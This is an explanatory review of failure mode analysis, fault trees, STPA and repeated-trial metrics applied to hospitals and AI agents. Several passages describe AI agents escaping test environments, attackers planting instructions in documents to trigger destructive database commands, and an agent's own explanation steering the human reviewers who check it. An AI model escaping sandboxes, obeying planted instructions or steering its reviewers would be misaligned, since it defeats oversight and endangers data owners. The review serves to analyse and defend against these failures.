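The trust's database held 22 relevant incident reports from three years. The groups had foreseen the kinds of failure in 13 of them. Of the other nine, seven involved omitted doses and two involved prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a drip instead of a tablet. Omitted doses were the most commonly reported failure, and neither group had listed them.

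The ratings did not match the reports either. The groups mostly gave severities of 5 to 7 out of 10, while the staff who reported incidents had recorded no harm or minor harm. The groups expected most failures to recur at least monthly, while the staff expected about once a year. This mismatch is weaker evidence against the groups, because hospital staff report few of their errors. In one study, spontaneous reports captured only 1% of prescribing errors. But under-reporting can't explain why the groups missed the omitted doses, since staff did report those.

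Shebl and colleagues concluded that FMEA is a useful way for staff to discuss a process, but that hospitals should not rely on it alone to set priorities. They also warned that a team can end up working to lower its risk priority numbers instead of making patients safer.

In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy (2026) had language models draft FMEAs from diagrams of car systems. The models' ratings matched expert-validated ratings 70–90% of the time, but the models could not reliably devise new ways to detect failures. Drafting FMEAs this way could save a lot of work. But if two groups of professionals can disagree as much as the antibiotic groups did, matching one set of expert ratings is limited evidence that the models' ratings are right.

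### Early uses on AI

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), Raji, Smart and colleagues proposed FMEA as part of the audits that companies run on their own AI products before launch. They knew of no earlier use of the method to examine ethical risks in large-scale AI products. In their procedure, auditors start the FMEA while mapping out the product and the people involved, use it to decide what to test, and update it with the test results.

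They illustrated the procedure with two invented clients. One wanted a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The stakes looked low, but the list of failure modes showed that the booth would exclude some autistic people and people from cultures where people are expected not to smile in formal photographs. The auditors could recommend using more varied training data and leaving the automatic trigger off unless the customer turns it on.

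The other client wanted a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could split up a family that might have recovered, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead. Raji and colleagues thought the company might have to halt or cancel this project. Both clients were fictional, so the examples illustrate the method but don't test whether it finds faults that other methods miss.

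In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people whose work at six companies involved assessing the social and ethical risks of AI, and asked what they thought of applying FMEA to AI systems. The researchers spent about five minutes explaining FMEA, using a car tyre as the example, and ten minutes discussing it. The answers are therefore first impressions from people who were not safety engineers.

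The participants liked having an ordered set of steps and had no trouble naming failure modes. One gave the example of a chatbot that responds less favourably to people from poorer postcodes. They were less sure that they could name every important failure, and one remarked that nobody knew whether some risks were 10% or 90% likely. Several expected resistance from employers. Companies reward product teams for launching products, and one manager thought this work would require hiring "an entirely new type of person".

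### Models without a fixed function

The participants also doubted that FMEA could work for a system with no defined application, such as a large language model. The first step is to list the system's functions. That list is short for a car tyre, but a language model has many possible uses, such as writing a poem, a contract or a discharge summary. One researcher added that a large model has no clear internal parts to go through, because its functions are spread across the whole network.

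This objection is sound for an FMEA of a bare model, but a hospital uses a particular application with particular users, and a team can list that application's functions. Medical device law already takes this approach. Raji and colleagues explain that the maker must state a device's intended use, which distinguishes a tongue depressor from an ice lolly stick. The same image-recognition program can pose very different risks depending on whether people use it to find cats or tumours.

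Failure mode and effects analysis works less well for a general chatbot that millions of people use for whatever they like. The developer can analyse a few common or dangerous uses, such as questions about medicines, but will miss others. The developer can also analyse the parts that have a definite job, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or the rules on which files the system may delete.

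An analysis of the application is also never quite finished, because the failure modes may change when the supplier replaces the underlying model, even if the screens and instructions stay the same. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a reliability claim applies only to the exact configuration that the user runs, and that developers should retest the affected parts after any change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow.

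### The Geneva study of discharge summaries

*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, by a Swiss team (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026), adapts FMECA to the task in the worksheet, clinical summaries written by language models. FMECA is the form of FMEA that adds a formal ranking by criticality.

A panel of eight experts from different disciplines reviewed the literature and brainstormed to produce a final list of 14 failure modes, grouped into categories. The panel also shortened the scales for occurrence, severity and detectability from ten points to five. This gives reviewers fewer chances to disagree over distinctions too fine to make reliably, such as between a 6 and a 7.

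The team then used GPT-OSS 120B, an openly available language model, to write 36 discharge summaries from the real records of four patients at the Geneva University Hospitals. Reviewers independently marked the failures in the summaries over two rounds. Their agreement improved between the rounds, reaching "moderate-to-substantial" for identifying failure modes and "good" for scoring severity and detectability. The reviewers rated the framework's usability at 79.2 out of 100 on an adapted System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire, and were confident in their evaluations.

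This is a better result than the antibiotic groups achieved, but the reviewers had an easier task because they shared a list of failure modes and read the same texts, while each antibiotic group started without a list. The study therefore provides evidence that people can apply a finished list fairly consistently, but not that a second panel would have come up with the same 14 failure modes. Good agreement on severity also doesn't mean that the scores are right, since reviewers can all overestimate the harm from an error, as the antibiotic groups may have done.

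The study also cannot establish how often each failure happens. Each patient had nine summaries, so an unusual feature of one record could affect a quarter of the sample. If none of the four patients had an allergy recorded only in a scanned letter, a failure to report such an allergy could not have appeared. Even in 36 unrelated summaries, a failure that affects one summary in a hundred would be absent about 70% of the time.

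An expert panel can identify plausible failures and judge which to address first. That is enough to decide what to test and where to add a check. However, the panel's ratings of how often each failure occurs are unverified until someone measures the rates.

### AI systems that act

A doctor reads a discharge summary before anyone acts on it. Suppose the hospital also lets its system book follow-up appointments and send the letters. Agents like this act on their own, which gives them more ways to fail. Pan and colleagues sort these failures into four levels.

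Level 1 covers the technical components. The model misreads a dose, or the program that fetches the notes returns an old version.

Level 2 covers the loop in which the agent plans, acts and checks the result. For example, the booking system responds slowly, so the agent keeps retrying until the patient has six appointments.

Level 3 covers conduct, meaning whether the agent does only what it has permission to do. An agent might fail at this level by sending the letter to a relative whom the patient never agreed to inform.

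Level 4 covers networks of agents and how people govern them. For example, one agent might shorten a patient's notes before passing them to another and leave out that the patient needs an interpreter.

Pan and colleagues use the levels in what they call an AI-FMEA. These are four of its 12 rows, in simplified wording:

| Failure mode | Level | Typical causes | Signs | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
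| Conditions drift away from those the system was built for | 1 | New users, sensors or policies | Errors on standard check cases | Monitoring, re-evaluation, cautious routing of cases |
| False or outdated memories | 2 | Stored information never expires, and nothing resolves conflicts | Agent keeps repeating unsupported claims | Filtering what goes in, expiry, deletion |
| Unsafe actions | 2–3 | Vague instructions, too many permissions, no way to undo | Attempts to delete data or use credentials | Minimal permissions, independent approval, undo |
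| Information lost between agents | 4 | Repeated summarising | Critical facts disappear along the way | Structured messages, source extracts, fewer handovers |

The table has a column for signs of failure, which makes it useful for planning how to monitor a system. It has no ratings, so a team would have to add its own. A general table could hardly include them, because the severity of an unsafe action depends on what the agent can reach. Another row covers agents that break out of a test environment and reach real systems. Pan and colleagues cite several recent cases of this in cybersecurity tests, and a panel working a few years earlier might well have left this failure out.

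Some failures do not fit in a single row of the analysis table. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single part appears to have failed. CSIRO's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA)*, a guide from Australia's national science agency, warns that the method can miss complex failures of the whole system because it works from the bottom up. A fault tree makes combinations of faults easier to find.

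### Lists drawn from recorded runs

Researchers can also list failure modes by reading records of what agents did. MAST, a taxonomy published by UC Berkeley researchers in 2025, has 14 failure modes drawn from recorded runs of systems in which several AI agents share a task. The modes include ignoring another agent's input, failing to ask for clarification and stopping too early. Human coders who applied the taxonomy reached an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

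Recorded runs can supply the frequencies that a panel lacks. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents that carry out investigations. Incorrect verification, in which an agent checks a wrong result and approves it, differed most in frequency between failed and successful runs. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS 120B. These differences give developers a good reason to work on verification first. However, half of the successful GPT-OSS 120B runs also contained this failure, so counting failure modes is different from counting failed tasks.

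A list of failure modes based on records reflects the systems that produced those records. The agents studied for MAST shared a coordinator and workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studied agents that each keep their own private information, and found no counterpart for three of the MAST modes, including losing the conversation history. It also found failures that MAST does not cover, such as "undiscovered capability". A developer who applies a published list to a different kind of system could therefore overlook some of its failures and spend time on others that can't happen in it.

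There are usually too many runs for people to read, so researchers often have a language model label the failures. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) describes how this can go wrong. The paper defines a failure mode called "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of a problem and later drops or misuses it. In tests of twelve models in eleven languages, collapse appeared to be the main failure everywhere. But the categories overlapped in 50.1% of failures, so collapse was often one of several labels that applied. In two of the translations, an essential clause was missing from a problem. The models had solved the problem as translated, but the labelling model recorded the mismatch with the official answer as bad reasoning.

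Severity may be harder to label than the type of failure. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared language models' labels for 18 defects in a system of AI agents. The labels agreed on category for 83% of the defects and on severity for 72%. The sample is small, but the difference is plausible because a record of a run shows what the agent did but often omits how that affected people.

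Records also contain only failures that have already happened. A panel can anticipate that the system might miss the allergy in the scanned letter before it processes any patients, while a study of past runs would find this failure only after it had occurred. Shebl and colleagues advised FMEA teams to draw on audits and incident reports as well as their own experience. The hospital could do this with little effort by keeping both the AI system's drafts and the versions that doctors sign. Each correction could suggest a new row for the worksheet, though the corrections would not reveal errors that doctors miss.

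## Fault trees for AI systems

An FMEA examines failures one at a time, so it can miss accidents that need several things to go wrong at once. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with one unwanted outcome, called the top event, and works backward to what could cause it, then to what could cause each of those causes. The analysis stops at basic events, which are faults simple enough to estimate or fix directly.

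Two kinds of logic gate connect the levels. An AND gate means the upper event happens only if every event below it happens, while an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

### A worked tree

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its customer database. The agent writes a command, an automatic check blocks it if it looks dangerous, and an employee has to approve whatever the check lets through. The top event is that the agent deletes live customer data. With invented numbers, the tree might look like this:

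- The agent deletes live customer data (OR)
  - A wrong command gets past both protections (AND)
    - The agent issues a wrong command: 1 in 1,000 tasks
    - The automatic check misses it: 5%
    - The approver misses it: 20%
  - A wrong command avoids both protections (AND)
    - The agent issues a wrong command: 1 in 1,000 tasks
    - The command is of a type that neither protection covers: 1%

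The second branch covers cases such as a change of settings. The agent might set the database's retention period to zero days, and the database would then delete the records itself. A check for deletion commands would miss this, and the company may not require approval for changes to settings.

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. This tree has two minimal cut sets. The first is the wrong command, the missed check and the missed approval, all of which must happen for the data to be lost this way. The second is the wrong command and the uncovered type. A cut set with only one event would be a single point of failure, which the FAA does not allow for catastrophic outcomes on aircraft.

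If the events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of its events:

Both protections miss: 0.001 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 10⁻⁵ per task

Neither protection applies: 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per task

Analysts usually estimate the probability of the top event by adding the probabilities of the cut sets, which gives 2 × 10⁻⁵ here. This rare-event approximation slightly overstates the risk because it double-counts commands of the uncovered type that both protections would have missed anyway. Those commands have a probability of 10⁻⁷, so the exact probability is 1.99 × 10⁻⁵. The approximation is useful only when the cut sets are rare, since two cut sets with probabilities of 60% and 70% would add up to 130%.

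At 1,000 tasks a day, the agent would delete live data about once every 50 days. A perfect automatic check would halve that rate by eliminating the first cut set. A perfect approver would eliminate the same cut set, so using both would reduce the rate no further than using one. Halving the number of wrong commands would also halve the rate, because both cut sets include a wrong command.

### Protections that fail together

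The first calculation assumes that the approver misses 20% of wrong commands whether or not the check has missed them too. But suppose that the check and the approver both read the same summary of the command, written by the agent. If the summary says "remove duplicate records" and leaves out that the records are live, it can mislead both of them. The approver might then miss 80% of the commands that the check missed:

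0.001 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 4 × 10⁻⁵ per task

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. It makes the first path four times as likely and raises the total to 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one deletion every 20 days.

Testing each protection separately would not reveal the problem. The approver could miss 80% of the wrong commands that the check misses and about 17% of those it catches, and still miss 20% overall. Both protections would then get the same test results as before. The company can detect the dependence only by testing both on the same commands and counting how often they fail together.

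A company without such a test can still bound the probability of the first path. If one protection misses 5% of wrong commands and the other misses 20%, at most 5% get past both, and possibly none do. The first path's probability is therefore between 0 and 5 × 10⁻⁵, and it is near the top of that range because of the shared summary.

### Correlated errors between language models

The company might use a second language model in place of the approver or as the automatic check. Several studies suggest that two separate models are much less independent than they appear.

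*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Random picking is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

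When one model checks another, both can make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade the rest and found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have given the same one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar problem in forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Across 568 questions, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. Asking all three models therefore added little to asking one.

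These two studies used single answers, but in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 test missions in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored them by fixed rules. In a third of the missions, both agents were copies of the same small model, Mistral Small 24B. One copy failed on 39.4% of these missions and the other on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, whereas independent agents with the same failure rates would both have failed on 14.6%. When at least one copy failed, both did 90% of the time.

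Some of this overlap could come from the handoff, since the second agent may inherit the first one's mistake. But when two copies worked separately and never saw each other's output, both still failed on about 83% of the missions that at least one of them failed. Some missions may be hard for any agent, which would have the same effect on the fault tree but would make using a different model less of a remedy.

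Using a different model reduced the dependence, but it remained large. With models from two vendors, both agents failed on 33.1% of missions, compared with the 14.0% expected if their failures were independent. Once the models were different, using another vendor made no consistent difference. Most of the tests used small models that failed often, but the problem persisted with a stronger one. When Grok 4.5 went first, it failed on only 1.7% of missions, and the published figures imply that the second agent failed on all of those too.

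Pan and colleagues cite this work when they warn engineers not to multiply the reliabilities of AI components without evidence of independence. Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence can also be unsafe. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated a case in which such a model matched every agent's failure rate and every pair's joint failure rate, but not the joint failure rate of all three agents. The model's supposedly safe lower limit on reliability was correct in 36% of trials with 250 missions but in only 1% of trials with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty around a wrong estimate.

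Models do not always fail together, and adding more of them can cause other problems. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models list the hazard statements on official web pages about chemicals, then combined their answers by majority vote. They put each model's measured failures into a network based on fault tree logic and included a small chance that the vote-counting step would fail.

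| System | Estimated chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Best model alone | 0.05–3.6% |
| Majority vote of three | 3.6–6.2% |
| Middle model alone | 8.2–12.6% |
| Worst model alone | 33.9–37.7% |

The vote protected against the worst model but did not clearly beat the best one, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. If the vote-counting step failed 5% of the time, most of the advantage over the middle model would disappear. The vote was wrong in only one of the 90 actual runs, so the network's estimate was somewhat pessimistic. The test used nine chemicals, ten times each, which is too few to establish whether the vote or the best model is more reliable.

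Most of these experiments gave two models the same task, whereas a reviewer has a different task and may have different information. The results therefore can't establish the 80% figure in the database example, but they do show that 20% is a poor default for a second language model that reads the same summary.

### Risk models for advanced AI

Several groups want to use fault trees and similar methods for much larger accidents. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a top event in which an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilises an election. The events below it include convincing fake videos, human overseers who fail to detect them, and recommendation algorithms that spread them. The example mixes AND and OR but doesn't specify how the gates connect, so a reader cannot yet work out its cut sets. Barrett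 and Baum's 2017 fault trees for a catastrophe caused by artificial superintelligence, which the paper also describes, have no numbers either.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) has assessors place each scenario in broad bands of likelihood and severity, because precise probabilities would be hard to defend for events with little or no history.

The models with the most numbers concern cyberattacks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, split the expected damage from one type of attack into four parts:

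Annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack's chance of success depends on a series of steps, such as getting into a network and avoiding detection. Analysts first estimate each part for attackers who use little or no AI. Experts then judge how the estimates would change if attackers had a model with a given benchmark score. Finally, a computer draws random values from the experts' ranges many times, which gives a spread of possible damage instead of a single figure.

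The companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies this method to a set of attack scenarios. It uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of one event can depend on whether another has happened. Most of the numbers are people's judgements, and some come from language models playing experts, so they are degrees of belief, not observed frequencies.

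Most current risk models also treat their parameters as independent, although this is rarely justified, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. For example, a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. But describing the dependence takes a lot of work, since a risk model with five parameters has ten pairs to consider and one with ten parameters has 45.

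### Accidents in which no part has failed

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises the more basic objection that safety is a property of the whole system, so nobody can establish it by assessing the parts one at a time. An accident can come from the way the parts interact even when each one works as designed.

Suppose an engineer asks the database agent to clear out the test records. The day before, another team had moved some live customer records into the database labelled "test". The agent starts the deletion as asked, the check allows it because its rules permit deletions in test databases, and the approver sees a routine request and approves it. The live data is lost even though the agent, the check and the approver all did what they were supposed to do.

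A fault tree can represent this accident if the analyst adds a basic event for a wrong label. But an analyst who asks how each protection might fail has little reason to think of that event.

Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to them. The next step is a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands that go down and the information that comes back. The analyst then considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe:

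| Way a command can be unsafe | Example for the database agent |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when the situation requires it | No one stops the agent while it deletes live records |
| Someone gives it when it is dangerous | The approver accepts a deletion in a database that now holds live data |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The approver accepts a deletion before the backup has finished |
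| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Permission for one clean-up is still active a week later |

Finally, the analyst works out how each unsafe command could occur. In the example, the approver has no way to learn that another team has moved customers. The remedy is to give the approver that information, since a more accurate approver would still lack it.

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA and two related methods to an AI coding agent inside a typical leading AI company to study how people might lose the ability to constrain, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time. They decided against fault trees because these trace accidents to failed parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

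One of their hazards is a stop command that arrives after the agent has done the damage. The safety team makes the right decision, but the command is late because the alert waited in a queue or approval took too long. In another pattern, which resembles the shared summary in the database example, a human reviewer receives the agent's explanation together with its code and tends to confirm that explanation instead of judging the code independently. More time would not solve this, since even a careful reviewer reads the explanation.

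These findings are plausible but unconfirmed. Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not observe a company at work. They acknowledge that other analysts might draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They did not rank the hazards they found because they had no data on how often any of them occur.

Other trials have found hazards that an analysis of the model alone could miss. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to a published safety argument for an AI system and concluded that STPA can find causes that a less structured analysis may overlook. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) noted that most earlier studies looked only at systems already in use. It extended the diagram to data collection and training, with an automatic emergency braking system as one of its cases. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*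 (2026) applied STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The hazards it found include a report being emailed before its errors are resolved.

Research on image generators has compared STPA directly with FMEA. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), the lead author spent 10 to 12 hours applying FMEA or STPA to each part of the development process. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes a comparison of the two methods and reports that STPA gave a more structured way to find sources of harm, including how a company organises its development work. One person did most of the analysis in the 2023 study, so the result may depend on that person's skill. None of these trials checked the hazards identified against later accidents, which would better test whether STPA finds the hazards that matter.

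Rismani and colleagues point out that STPA does not address how likely a risk is. A company that finds 40 unsafe commands needs at least rough frequencies to decide which to fix first. It could sensibly use STPA to look for possible accidents, then analyze the most serious ones with a fault tree.

### Unknown rates and adversaries

Rough frequencies may be hard to get. A factory engineer can look up how often a type of valve sticks, but nobody has a comparable record for most failures of advanced AI. Jackson and colleagues explain that experts struggle to give informed estimates without data to start from. Benchmarks are a weak substitute because they measure whether a model can do something, not how often someone will use it to cause harm. Even the baseline for cyberattacks is getting harder to measure, because attacks made without AI are becoming difficult to identify.

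Attackers can make a failure much more likely. The 1% in the database tree is how often the agent issues, by chance, a command that neither protection covers. An attacker who can plant instructions in a document that the agent reads would choose such a command every time. If this happened in one task in 1,000, the second path would have a probability of 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵. Touzet and colleagues similarly argue that someone sending fraudulent emails learns from the first 100 failures, so the failure rate of those attempts is a poor guide to the next one. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, conclude that full probabilistic analysis is impractical for systems built on language models, particularly against attackers who adapt.

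Analysts also cannot easily check the results against past events, as they can check a flood risk model against flood records, because the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened. Since each model covers only some scenarios, Jackson and colleagues report that many of the estimates may work only as lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company choose between two precautions, but a regulator deciding whether a system is safe enough needs an upper bound.

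### Using a tree without its numbers

Murray and colleagues reply that building a risk model is valuable even before anyone adds numbers, because it exposes gaps in the evidence and bottlenecks where one precaution could block many routes to harm. The database tree supports this. Even without percentages, it shows two facts the company can act on immediately: one path avoids both protections, and every path includes a wrong command.

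Rough numbers can also be enough to choose between precautions. Suppose the company can either show the approver the full command instead of the summary or extend both protections to settings changes. If seeing the full command brings the approver's miss rate back to 20%, the first option lowers the risk by 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the second by about 10⁻⁵. The first remains better even if the true rate of wrong commands is ten times higher or lower, because that rate affects both paths equally. The choice depends on how often the two protections fail together, so the company should measure that first.

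Some precautions don't require probability estimates. Gutfraind and Bier point to a catalogue of more than 100 strategies from engineering, medicine and other fields, including safety margins, barriers that contain damage and designs that fail safely. They describe a trial on a question-answering system built on a language model, in which reviewers judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project. The team had already considered or used another 31%. The trial concerned made-up answers, so it provides little evidence about attackers. Another precaution is to layer several different filters, but its value depends on the filters failing independently, which is doubtful if every filter is a language model.

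A firmer option for the database is to give the agent an account that cannot delete live records or change how long the database keeps them. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they reviewed, from nuclear power to finance, combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. They argue that today's AI models are too opaque to provide such guarantees themselves. Conventional software around the model sometimes can. If the database enforces the restriction, it closes both paths in the tree, however often the agent makes a mistake or an attacker misleads it.

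An analyst can establish this by reading the permissions, and can find a missing protection or a shared source of information the same way. Reading won't show how often an agent issues wrong commands, so if the agent needs permission to delete records, someone has to run it many times and count the wrong ones.

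## Repeated trials and the testing of rare failures

Counting wrong commands over many tasks gives the company an average error rate. Repeating each task several times also shows whether the errors come from a few tasks the agent always gets wrong or could occur on any task. For errors that occur at random, the company needs a retry or an independent check.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers summarise repeated runs with two measures that differ by one character. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which a system succeeds at least once in k attempts. Pass^k is the share on which it succeeds in all k. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and the attempts are independent:

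pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With p = 0.9 and four attempts, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%. With one attempt the two measures are the same, so researchers often call the ordinary success rate pass@1.

Pass@k suits tasks where a good attempt can be reliably recognised. For example, a programmer can have a model write ten versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. When an airline's AI agent decides on refunds, each decision goes straight to a customer and the airline can't choose among several attempts, so pass^k is the relevant measure.

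Two agents with the same success rate can score very differently on these measures:

| Agent | Success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

Evaluators often run each task more than k times and average over every possible choice of k runs. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six runs, five of the 15 ways to choose four runs leave out the error, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48%. That method overestimates pass^4 on average, and the bias is worst when there are few runs.

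### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind used both measures in a benchmark of easy questions that it released in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 text and image prompts, such as a request to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic.

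Under the main score, "family pass^4", a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each (Faisal, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, 2026). That requires 16 correct answers, not the four the name might suggest.

Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt and solved every family at least once, but their average family pass^4 was 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest with 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored lowest of the five with 80.5%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, outside the top five, scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%.

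Some drop from 97% is inevitable when a model has to be right 16 times. The size of the drop depends on how the errors are distributed, as a calculation with a single-attempt accuracy of 97% shows:

| How the errors fall | Chance of 16 correct answers |
|---|---|
| Independently on every answer (0.97¹⁶) | 61% |
| Each prompt is always right or always wrong, independently of the others (0.97⁴) | 89% |
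| Each family is always right or always wrong | 97% |

The score requires sixteen correct answers, so a model with 97% single-attempt accuracy would score about 61% (0.97¹⁶) if its errors were independent. The models did far better than that. GPT-6.2 Astra, with a single-attempt accuracy of 97.8%, would score about 70% if its errors were independent, but it scored 92.4%. A reader who thought the score required only four correct answers would compare 85.8% with about 89% (0.97⁴) and wrongly conclude that the errors were roughly independent.

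The errors cluster in a small number of families. At 97% accuracy, a set of 16 answers contains 0.48 errors on average, so if only 14.2% of the sets contain any error, those sets must average more than three errors each. This clustering helps developers list failure modes, because they can investigate a cluster of errors and warn users about it. It also makes asking again a less reliable way to fix errors, since a prompt that has gone wrong once is more likely than others to go wrong on the next attempt.

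Most of the clusters involve images. Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. In 31% of them the model misjudged a position, direction or path, and in 23% it miscounted objects. Images would have featured in many of the errors anyway, because 316 of the 544 prompts include one (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). But Kelly and colleagues also found that letting models reason longer helped much less with visual tasks than with text.

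These failure rates do not apply to easy questions in general. The researchers started from errors that people had shared on social media, and kept a new seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would seem absurd in such a capable model. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes failures more common in the benchmark than in everyday use. Estimating the difference would require knowing how often users ask such questions.

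The questions are also not as easy as the name suggests. According to Faisal, a seed question stayed in the final set only if at least three of four human raters answered it correctly, yet the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher than that across the whole benchmark. People would probably also score lower if they had to be right 16 times, so a low family pass^4 does not by itself mean that a model is less dependable than the person it might replace.

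### Agents on repeated runs

Humanity's First Exam tests single answers. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on longer tasks that involve using tools, and had each agent attempt each task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The tasks were the 165 in GAIA and 26 from τ-bench, a simulated customer service desk where agents change bookings and issue refunds. τ-bench has 50 airline tasks, but the researchers left out 24 in which an earlier team had found errors.

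They divide reliability into four dimensions: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. All of the scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

Consistency has three parts with equal weight. One is whether the outcome is the same each time. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t, and there are T tasks, then:

Outcome consistency = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five runs succeed or all five fail, because both outcomes are perfectly repeatable. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five runs give only a rough estimate. An agent equally likely to succeed or fail on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five runs can't split evenly between success and failure.

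The second part compares, across runs, how often the agent takes each type of action and in what order. The third measures how much its use of resources such as time and money varies.

Outcome consistency was low to modest for all the models, and agents often failed on some runs of a task they could solve. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more between runs.

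The experiment may have overstated the models' consistency. The researchers set the models' "temperature", which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero wherever they could. Many products use a higher temperature, which adds more variation. Even at zero, runs differed, for example because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, have no such setting, so the researchers ran them at their defaults.

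Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that remains when conditions change. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the score is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9. The score can't exceed 1. The overall score is the average across three kinds of change: faults in the tools, new data formats and rewordings of the request.

Rewording the requests affected performance most. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each request in five ways that kept its meaning but imitated real users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. Some models handled the rewording much better than others. Most did well with faulty tools and changed formats, and the paper calls it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than a casually worded request.

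The result for faulty tools is weaker than it looks. The researchers set faults to affect 20% of tool calls, but the code that injected the faults also retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries would fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). If the code ran as published, the agent had to deal with a fault on only about 2% of calls, so high scores might reflect a mild test.

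Predictability is whether an agent's stated confidence is a guide to its success. After each task, the agent rated its confidence c from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this with the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure, using the Brier score over the T tasks:

Predictability = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (cₜ − yₜ)²

The paper also reports two components, calibration and discrimination, separately. A well-calibrated agent's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Discrimination measures whether an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong. Calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models are worse than their predecessors.

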